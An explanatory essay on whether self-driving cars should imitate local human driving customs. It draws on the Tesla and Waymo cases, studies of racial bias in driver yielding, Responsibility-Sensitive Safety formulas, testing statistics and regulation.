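Automation adds a problem of scale. Suppose that rolling through a stop sign carries a one in 10 million chance of hitting somebody. A driver who does it five times a day would hit somebody an average of once every 5,500 years, and may reasonably feel that it is harmless. A fleet of 50,000 cars would hit somebody an average of once every 40 days. Fifty thousand human drivers would cause as many crashes, but each would have made their own choice, and they would not all overlook the same kind of cyclist. In a fleet, one company makes the choice for every car, and the cars all have the same blind spots because they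 run the same software.

A fleet that copies common practice can also keep it going. Suppose automated cars make up 30% of traffic and always do what most vehicles do. If most vehicles roll through stop signs, all the automated cars will too. Even if people then gradually gave up the habit, rolling would remain the majority practice until fewer than about 29% of human drivers did it, since 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 is about 0.5. Learning only from human drivers avoids this problem, but the cars' behavior would still set an example for people.

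### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of customers who were trying out its Full Self-Driving (Beta) system. The update let cars roll through some stop signs, as many people do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, lists seven conditions. A car would roll through only if:

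- the feature was on in the car's settings;
- the junction was an all-way stop;
- the car was moving at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had a good enough view on the approach;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

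Tesla met the regulator to discuss the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022, and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars. It planned to switch the feature off with another software update from early February, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature. The filing still lists 100% of the recalled cars as having the defect, because the defect was the feature itself, working as designed.

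The conditions seem carefully designed to make the practice safe, but they also remove most of the reason to copy it. If no other road user is near the junction, a full stop can't confuse anyone except a driver behind. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a complete stop on an empty street, but she would lose only a few seconds.

A full stop also protects people the car has failed to notice. Tesla's conditions required only that the car detect no pedestrians, and it could miss one who was there. At 5.6 mph a car covers 2.5 metres every second, and stopping gives its sensors more time to detect a cyclist coming out from behind a hedge.

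In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the Full Self-Driving Beta system. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour included failing to come to a complete stop, although Tesla had disabled the rolling-stop feature a year earlier. A named feature is easier to remove than rolling stops that a driving policy has learned by imitating human drivers.

### Speeding with the traffic

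American drivers routinely exceed speed limits by 10 to 15 mph, according to Claims Journal, which gives the example of trying to join the New Jersey Turnpike at the legal speed. The argument for copying human drivers is most plausible here. If the limit is 60 mph and everyone else is driving at 75, drivers coming up behind a car that obeys the limit are going 15 mph faster and have to brake or change lanes.

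One specialist in the interview study said that automated cars should match the speed of traffic when keeping to the limit would increase risk, but should follow the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it. These opinions are consistent if each practice is judged by its risk rather than by how common it is.

A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 75 mph it has 56% more than at 60 and needs about 56% more distance to brake. Matching faster traffic makes the car less likely to be hit from behind, but it also makes most other crashes worse. Which effect is larger will depend on the road, and the specialist offered a judgement rather than a measurement.

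Speeding is also only partly a convention. Many drivers would still want to speed if everyone else slowed down to the limit, because they would arrive sooner. Other drivers rely on a car in a fast lane not to go much slower than the rest. An automated car can usually meet that expectation by staying in the slow lane. Joining a motorway is harder, because the car has to fit into a gap moving at 75 mph.

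A large fleet might change the speed of traffic on a motorway, even though a single car can't. If a fifth of the cars on a busy road kept to the limit, many of the drivers behind them would have to slow down too. A company that tells each of its cars to match the traffic is ignoring the fleet's own effect on the traffic's speed.

### Drivers who yield to some people more than others

Experiments at crosswalks provide the clearest examples of a practice that a machine shouldn't learn. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) asked three Black and three White men to cross a two-lane, one-way street in downtown Portland at a marked crosswalk with no traffic signal. All six men were in their twenties, had similar heights and builds, and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers.

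Each man made 15 crossings. A researcher cued him to reach the kerb as a group of cars came within about 300 feet. He faced the traffic and waited until a driver clearly yielded. Observers hidden from the drivers counted the cars that passed and timed the wait. The analysis covers 88 crossings and 168 drivers.

| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that passed first | 2.02 | 0.98 |
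| Average wait | 9.79 s | 7.40 s |
| First car stopped | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| Two or more cars passed first | 45.2% | 22.2% |

The difference in how often the first car stopped could easily be due to chance. The other differences were statistically significant, but each group had only three men, so something about one of them could have affected the results. Oregon law required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had stepped into the road, so the study measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law.

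Kahn and colleagues followed this up with women as well as men, at the intersection that the city later marked. Before the markings went in, so few drivers stopped for anyone that any difference would have been hard to see. Afterwards, the first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians. Average waits no longer differed. However, drivers who stopped for White pedestrians did so behind the painted stop line more than half of the time, compared with less than a third of the time for Black men. (Only one Black woman took part in this phase.)

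Coughenour, Clark and colleagues (2017) found in *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* that, at a crosswalk in a high-income area, more cars drove through while a Black pedestrian was in the road than while a White one was. Based on the three studies together, some drivers probably treat Black pedestrians worse, though how they do so varies by site.

A policy cloned from drivers who yield less often to Black pedestrians could learn to do the same from camera images, even without labels for race. Software that gives the policy only each person's position and speed would prevent this, but the bias could return through other data. For example, if a map layer records how often drivers yield at each crossing, cars might yield less in neighbourhoods where most pedestrians are Black.

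Engineers can test for this problem using pairs of scenes that differ only in the pedestrian's appearance. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, detecting a gap between 59% and 49% takes about 390 scenes of each kind, which is not many for a simulator.

Nobody would lose anything if drivers stopped treating some pedestrians worse than others. No pedestrian plans a crossing around being treated worse, and a car that stops for everyone who is waiting won't create a dangerous surprise. Kahn and colleagues recommend road designs that make yielding feel less optional to drivers, and a developer can make yielding a rule for the car.

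### Waymo's more assertive cars

By June 2025 San Franciscans had noticed Waymo's cars driving less timidly. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes the cars starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, as most human drivers do, although this is technically against the rules.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary for the service to grow in San Francisco. He also gave an example of a conflict between two traffic rules, one against crossing a double yellow line and one against obstructing traffic. When a stopped delivery truck blocks the lane, a person would cross the line to get past, and Waymo's cars now do too.

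Reactions to Waymo's more aggressive driving varied. A frequent passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown told Bindley that they now manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver. A pedestrian was startled when a car began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo after watching it make a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins called the change bizarre for a company whose main argument for its cars is safety. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* warned that the public could turn quickly against cars that seem impatient, even if they crash less often.

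It is hard to tell from this whether the cars became safer or less safe. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 100 million miles, but that figure includes years of the older, more polite driving. Comparing crash rates on the same streets before and after the software change would be much more informative.

The examples also differ in how they affect other people. Passing the delivery truck clears the road for everyone behind. The illegal U-turn helped at most the car's own passenger. Moving off just behind a pedestrian saves the passenger perhaps a second and frightens the pedestrian. "Assertive" describes all three, so the word isn't much use for deciding what a car should do.

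### What specialists would allow

Suryana and colleagues asked their 18 interviewees about a similar case. An automated car is behind a cyclist riding at half its speed on a road with a solid double yellow line. The passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

Only one interviewee, the specialist in the legal side of automated driving, said outright that the car *should* stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, for reasons that included keeping traffic moving and sparing the cyclist the stress of a car following close behind. Others predicted what the car or its passenger would do without saying what the car should do.

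One interviewee wanted cars to adapt to regional habits, such as who yields to whom. Another, who also favoured keeping up with traffic, warned against copying unsafe habits. The researchers present both views as lessons of the study, but each is based on very few interviewees. They recruited interviewees from their own contacts and through referrals, and most were Dutch, American or British.

From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines:

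1. Safety always comes first.
2. Where strict obedience to the law would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing, provided that safety is "fully maintained".
3. Obeying the law is the default, and departures from it need tight limits and a justification.

The second guideline is very permissive, because breaking almost any traffic rule makes somebody's journey quicker or more comfortable. Its safeguard is also hard to apply, because driving in the opposite lane always adds some risk. If the rules were ranked with law above comfort, comfort could never justify crossing the line. A workable version would need numbers, such as how far ahead the opposite lane must be clear.

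### What the law requires

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a car to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally". The Act also requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

This standard is higher than that of the average driver. The UK Government's consultation explains that the average includes people who are distracted, drunk, or capable but careless. A practice therefore doesn't meet the standard just because most drivers follow it. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter definition for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

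The British draft groups careful and competent behaviour under five themes, including obeying traffic rules and interacting with other road users. The government has also drafted a principle about designing vehicles for the territory where they operate, which gives some support to learning local practice. The consultation doesn't explain what a car should do when custom and law conflict. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions and objective measures.

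The United Nations regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same standard, "competent and careful". Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, adds that automated driving systems can't rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. So a car couldn't learn a city's customs by itself as it drove. Its developer would have to collect the data, retrain the software and check it before releasing it.

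American states write their own traffic laws, and many of those laws are written as if there is always a driver to punish. California police had no power to cite a car without a driver, so the officers in San Bruno could only talk to a Waymo employee through the car's speaker.

| Rule | What it requires or allows | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's statement of safety principles | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers | In draft. The consultation closed on 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final text to go to Parliament in 2027 |
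| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful human driver | Adopted on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and due to take effect in early 2027 |
| California's Assembly Bill 1777 | Police may give the company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law | Operative since July |

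### Sorting four customs

Five questions help decide which customs a machine should follow. The first is whether the custom coordinates anything, because the argument for conforming applies only to customs that do. For those customs, the remaining questions are about the people affected and who has the authority to accept the risk for them.

| | Pittsburgh left | Rolling stop | Crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction | Flashing headlights to give way |
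|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it coordinate? | Yes | Barely, if nobody is near | A little, by freeing the queue | Yes, if both drivers read it the same way |
| Whom does it endanger? | Both drivers, and pedestrians on the road the turning car enters | Anyone the car fails to detect | Oncoming drivers and cyclists | Anyone who acts on a misread flash |
| Is it lawful? | Waiting briefly usually is. Turning first is not | No | It depends on the place and the obstruction | It varies |
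| Who bears the cost? | The queue behind the waiting car, and those pedestrians | Mostly people on foot or on bicycles | Oncoming traffic | The person who trusted the flash |
| Who may decide? | The company, about waiting. Lawmakers, about turning first | Lawmakers | Lawmakers or regulators | The company, about reading flashes. Road authorities, about sending them |

An automated car can reasonably wait for an oncoming driver who is about to make a **Pittsburgh left**, unless someone is walking across the road that driver would enter. The automated car shouldn't turn first itself, because that is illegal and it can rarely be sure enough that the oncoming driver will yield.

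A **rolling stop** fails almost every question. Lawmakers could permit it at certain junctions if they thought the time saved was worth the risk. A carmaker that makes this decision alone accepts a risk on behalf of pedestrians who gain nothing from it.

**Crossing a solid line** is the best candidate for a regulated exception, because a car that refuses to cross can block a street until a truck finishes unloading. The exception could specify how much clear road the car must see. Suppose passing the truck means driving 40 metres in the opposite lane at 5 metres per second, which takes 8 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in that time, so the automated car needs a clear view of at least 151 metres, plus a margin. If it can't see that far, it should wait or ask a remote operator for help.

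**Flashing headlights** can mean "go ahead" or "I'm coming through", depending on the driver. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to flash only to show that they are there. If 90% of flashes from oncoming drivers in a city mean "go ahead", a flash alone doesn't give a turning car the 97% confidence it needs. The car can count the flash as evidence, along with whether the other vehicle is slowing down. Flashing its own headlights is riskier, because a person who trusts the signal may step or drive into the path of a vehicle in the next lane whose driver hasn't agreed to stop.

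## Showing that learned behaviour is safe

A car that learns a city's customs and leaves out the ones it shouldn't copy can still be dangerous, because it can also learn human drivers' mistakes. Waymo estimates that people have about 3.8 crashes with injuries per million miles on the streets where its driverless cars operate. A fleet that drove exactly as those people do would have the same rate. Training on many drivers averages out some individual slips but keeps mistakes that most of them share, such as following too closely.

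A system that copies human drivers almost perfectly can also fail in situations those drivers never got into, such as being in a lane closed for roadworks. Testing it on more recordings of the same drivers won't reveal the problem.

### Limits around a learned policy

One remedy is to have a simpler program check each action the policy proposes against fixed rules before the car carries it out. If the action breaks a rule, the program substitutes another, usually braking. Engineers can then make some guarantees without understanding the neural network, as long as the sensors correctly detect what is on the road.

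Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules at Mobileye, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* or RSS. They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the others from driving into it. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never causes one. It formalises five rules of common sense:

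- don't hit the car in front;
- don't cut in recklessly;
- don't insist on the right of way, because others have to give it;
- take care where the view is limited;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For following another car, the rule sets a minimum gap:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder. B is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

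Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. With a response time of 1 second, the gap is

15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1 = 38 metres.

With a response time of 0.5 seconds, it is

7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 26 metres.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. A car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, the car must brake once its response time has passed, and the formula leaves just enough room for that. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops, and in both cases the same argument applies again. The car can check its distance from each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the result with theorem-proving software and extends the proof to working code.

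The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a software version of RSS, notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared. Behind such a car, the gap in the example would have to be 43 metres, so a car following at 38 metres could hit it.

### When the limit forbids the custom

In Germany, drivers commonly leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, according to Intel. At 54 km/h that is 27 metres. A car that responds in 0.5 seconds can follow this custom within the RSS limit, but one that takes a full second can't.

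In dense traffic the conflict is worse. If drivers in a busy queue at the same speed leave 20 metres between cars, and each car is 5 metres long, a lane carries 2,160 cars an hour. With gaps of 38 metres it would carry about 1,260. If a single automated car keeps 38 metres in this queue, other drivers will move into the gap, and each time the automated car will have to drop back again. A policy trained on local drivers would have learned to leave a smaller gap, but the limit prevents this.

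Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built this tension into the model. A larger B makes the assumptions safer but the driving more timid. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and, in the example, keep a gap of 52 metres. They want regulators to set the parameter values, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*", because it depends on what a society accepts.

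Enforcement tolerates much shorter gaps than RSS does. Austria tells drivers to leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly, but oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance* describes the recordable offence as a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, or 7 to 14 metres at 130 km/h. At that speed, with the values above and a response time of 1 second, RSS would require 137 metres.

A similar limit at the Pittsburgh junction would allow a car to wait for a turning driver but not to turn first itself. Waiting is easy to permit because a stationary car can't run into anything ahead. For the turn, suppose the oncoming car is stopped 12 metres from the turning car's path and could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It could get there in about 3.5 seconds, and the turning car may need 4 seconds to clear the lane. A limit that allows for the oncoming driver setting off at once therefore forbids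 the turn, even if local drivers usually wait.

### Fitting the limit to local drivers

Several studies have tried to make RSS less conservative by fitting it to local driving. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, used three hours of drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways. Her method searches for the values of ρ, a, b and B that bring the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps drivers left, while requiring the formula to class the gaps in near-emergencies as too short. The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds, but Elli then replaced it with an assumed 0.5 seconds for an automated car. With the other values from the worked example, that change alone would cut the gap from 63 metres to 26.

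*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) instead sets b to 6 metres per second squared so that the RSS distance roughly matches the German half-the-speed rule. This requires the following car to brake harder than the 4 metres per second squared that Intel quotes from German driving schools.

*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the formula's worst-case acceleration, *a*, with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and adds a small gap for when traffic is at a standstill. For a car at a steady 15 metres per second, the first change alone reduces the required distance from 38 metres to 29. On 5,923 ordinary car-following episodes from Shanghai, simulated cars drove faster and closer together with the new formula than with the original. RSS also made at least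 80% of 223 near-crashes less severe than they had been with the human driver. With one of the two controllers tested, the average minimum time to collision in most near-crashes rose from 1.65 seconds to 4.08.

Intel had considered a similar change and decided against it. A car may accelerate when its software hasn't planned to, for example on a slope, and if regulators adopt the formula as law, the gap will be compulsory regardless of what the software planned. The Shanghai results suggest that the change is worthwhile in ordinary traffic, but they can't resolve Intel's objection, which concerns the rare moments when the car's estimate of its own acceleration is wrong.

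Other projects loosen the limit further. *SafeCast* (2025) estimates braking and acceleration limits from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles. *Optimization of Adaptive Cruise Control Strategies Based on the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Model* (2025) takes its parameters from a model of Shanghai drivers. Its controller treats the RSS distance as a target to balance against comfort, so the car may not always keep that distance and the safety proof no longer applies.

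A safety limit fitted to local driving can permit the mistakes it was meant to catch. If everyone in a city tailgates, a formula fitted to their following distances will permit tailgating. It makes more sense to use local data for what other people do, such as how hard they brake, and to base the car's own margin on what it can physically do. Even then, people in ordinary recordings usually brake less hard than they could. Only 0.15% of Elli's cases involved braking of 4 metres per second squared or more.

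### Speed and force near people

Robots that work beside people have comparable limits, one of which requires the robot to slow down or stop before a person can reach it. Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25, so the robot must start reacting when they are at least 0.89 metres apart. If the arm moves at a quarter of that speed and stops in 0.1 seconds, about 0.36 metres is enough.

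The other kind lets the robot touch people but limits how hard it can press or strike them. Speed matters here too, because a faster arm hits harder.

Either limit can rule out part of a skill. A fitter may seat a bearing with one sharp push of 200 newtons, which a robot capped at 100 newtons can't copy. Building up slowly to 100 newtons would be a different technique and might not seat the bearing. The workshop could allow the full push only when sensors show nobody is within reach. Margins around people can also be too wide for a robot to be useful, as Kretzschmar and colleagues found with the conventional planner that kept stopping.

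### From simulation to public roads

A limit covers only the dangers its designers wrote down. A following-distance rule, for example, does not stop a car from driving into an empty lane that workers have closed. Developers therefore also need evidence about how the whole car behaves, which they usually gather in stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show about the Pittsburgh left | What it can miss |
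|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The policy drives through thousands of versions of a rare encounter | Whether the car stops if a second driver also turns, or a pedestrian steps out | Reactions that the simulated drivers lack |
| Silent running | A person drives while software records what the policy would have done | How often the policy would have waited when the person did | How other drivers respond to the policy's choices |
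| Supervised driving | The car drives, with a person ready to take over | Whether real drivers understand the car | Rare events, and what would have happened without a takeover |
| Staged release | Driverless cars start in a small area and expand | Failure rates over many encounters | Conditions outside that area |

Simulation is the only practical way to practise an event that happens once in 10,000 hours. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. A simulator that accurately predicts one policy's crash rate may be wrong about the next, because the new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses people, and the simulator doesn't model their confusion. This matters especially for local practice, since how people react to an odd manoeuvre depends on what they expect there. Silent running, in which the software makes decisions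 without controlling the car, avoids simulated drivers, but it is an open-loop test, so it can't show how people would react to those decisions.

During supervised driving, developers often count how many times the safety driver takes over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can go a long way on quiet roads without a takeover and still be unfit for heavy traffic, so neither few takeovers nor many miles are enough to show that it is safe. They add that changing a single line of the planning code resets the count to zero, because nobody can be sure the change didn't introduce a fault. Retraining a neural network changes far more than a line, so in practice developers have to argue that some of the old evidence still applies.

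They make that argument in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and crash statistics to check that judgement afterwards. At a Pittsburgh junction, a safety case might claim that waiting on a fresh green to let an oncoming car turn doesn't create unreasonable risk. The developer would need evidence that the waiting car detects people on the crossing, that drivers behind it have room to stop, and that it sets off again if the other driver doesn't turn. The case should also state its assumptions, such as that only one car will turn. If the monitoring described earlier shows that second cars have begun to follow the first, the developer knows which assumption has failed.

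### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car meets 10,000 drivers waiting to turn left and handles every encounter safely. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If p is the chance of failure in one encounter, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. With n = 10,000, the car's record supports a failure rate below about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1 in 2,100.

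A failure rate of 1 in 3,300 encounters may not be good enough. If a car meets a waiting driver once every 10 hours, 10,000 encounters take 100,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each on the road for 15 hours a day, would have 1,500 such encounters daily and fail about once every two days. Whether that matters depends on the failure. Blocking the junction for a few seconds is a nuisance, but a city will not accept cars turning into pedestrians at that rate.

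The rule also assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble future ones. Ten thousand clear afternoons say little about snow.

Testing for fatal accidents takes many more miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, and estimate that showing a car matches it would take more than 30 million miles of testing at 30 miles per hour. By the rule of three, the car would have to drive 90 million miles without a fatal accident. Showing that it is a thousand times safer than a human driver, which they think society will demand, would take 90 billion miles.

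### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes over that distance than average human drivers would have had on comparable streets, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes with injuries | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
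| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The intersection figure is striking because intersections are where drivers most often have to negotiate who goes first. It doesn't show that Waymo's cars negotiate as local people do, since a car that always gives way would also have few crashes there. Waymo's cars also did better than people in rear-end crashes, but by the smallest margin. If they surprise the drivers behind them by braking where a person wouldn't, it would show up in these crashes, but the totals don't separate crashes in which a Waymo was hit from those in which it hit someone.

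The human figure includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. A separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies can't be compared this way because they don't publish how far their cars drive.

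Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the headline figure is weak evidence about freeway driving. Crash rates also don't count dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone.

### School buses, roadworks and a police traffic break

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department cited the cars' repeated entry into work zones, including similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo replied that the encounters on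 Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 in connection with a recall over detecting construction zones. In June it told the federal regulator about more than a dozen cases of its vehicles entering closed freeway work zones. It later resumed the service, and the November incidents followed. Waymo has now, in effect, gone back a stage on freeways. It has stopped driverless freeway rides in every city but still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and it continues to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

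The bar is consistent with Waymo's good crash record. If driverless cars had entered closed work zones 20 times without hurting anyone, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an injury risk above about 14% per entry. A regulator who waited for the crash statistics to get worse would not act until a car had hit a road worker.

Waymo issued an earlier software recall in December 2025, after the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that the company's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing.

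In each of these failures, the car missed a signal to stop or keep out, but local practice could have helped more in some cases than in others.

A car that passes a stopped school bus has failed to recognise the bus's signals or to apply a written rule, rather than to learn an unwritten practice. The law says when drivers must stop, the bus displays standard signals, and the rule is in every driver's handbook. Learning from local drivers might even make the problem worse if some of them pass the bus too.

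**Entering a construction closure** was mostly a failure of the same kind. Cones, barriers and signs follow published standards, and a recall about detecting work zones suggests that the cars failed to perceive them properly. But crews also improvise. They may leave a gap in the cones for their own trucks, and experienced drivers know without thinking that the gap isn't for them. A car could learn that from people. Three cars entered the same closure, which also illustrates the danger of a fleet whose cars all have the same blind spots.

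**Trying to pass the police** comes closest to a failure to learn unwritten practice. In a traffic break, officers slow traffic by driving in front of it, often weaving across the lanes. The duty to obey the police is written law, and a handbook can describe the manoeuvre. But many drivers who have never read about it still understand it, because they see patrol cars driving oddly and everyone else dropping back. In the video Potter describes, an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. A car that had learned to take cues from surrounding drivers would have had a good reason to hang back, even if it didn't recognise a traffic break.

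In all three cases, somebody with authority over the road had changed what cars could do there, and the cars drove on regardless. None involved a convention between drivers like the Pittsburgh left. Before freeway service resumes, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By the rule of three, driving through 300 varied work zones without an error would support a failure rate below 1%. Because any one car rarely encounters these hazards, most of the evidence will probably have to come from staged tests and simulation.

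### Help from remote staff

As Waymo has expanded to 15 US cities, its cars have kept meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). When a driverless car can't work out what to do, it can request help from a person at a remote centre. That person usually looks at the camera images and answers a question, such as whether the lane ahead is closed, or suggests a path, while the car's software still does the driving and checks for collisions.

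Asking remote staff for advice works well when the car has time to wait. A 20-second wait for an answer is tolerable when a delivery truck blocks the lane. At a Pittsburgh junction, the oncoming driver has about a second to show that they are yielding, so remote staff can't help with the decision. On a freeway, a car at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in 10 seconds, and stopping there to wait for advice creates a new danger. The car also has to detect that it needs help, and it won't request any if it misclassifies a closed lane as open.

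Demand for help can rise suddenly because the cars in a city can all meet the same problem at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every 5 hours, and each request takes a person one minute to answer. Three or four people would be kept busy. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and each car requests help every 5 minutes, the work takes 200 people. A similar surge happened in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025, and some of Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for answers. Human drivers treat dark signals as a four-way stop and sort out the order among themselves, so a car that had learned to do this confidently would have needed less help.

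The person who answers the car's question may be in another state or country and unfamiliar with local custom. Someone who has never seen a Pittsburgh left might see a car stopped at a green light and tell the automated car behind it to go round. Companies could route such questions to staff who know the city, and have experienced local drivers review a sample of the answers. The reviewed answers would also be useful training data, since each concerns a situation the policy had not learned to handle.
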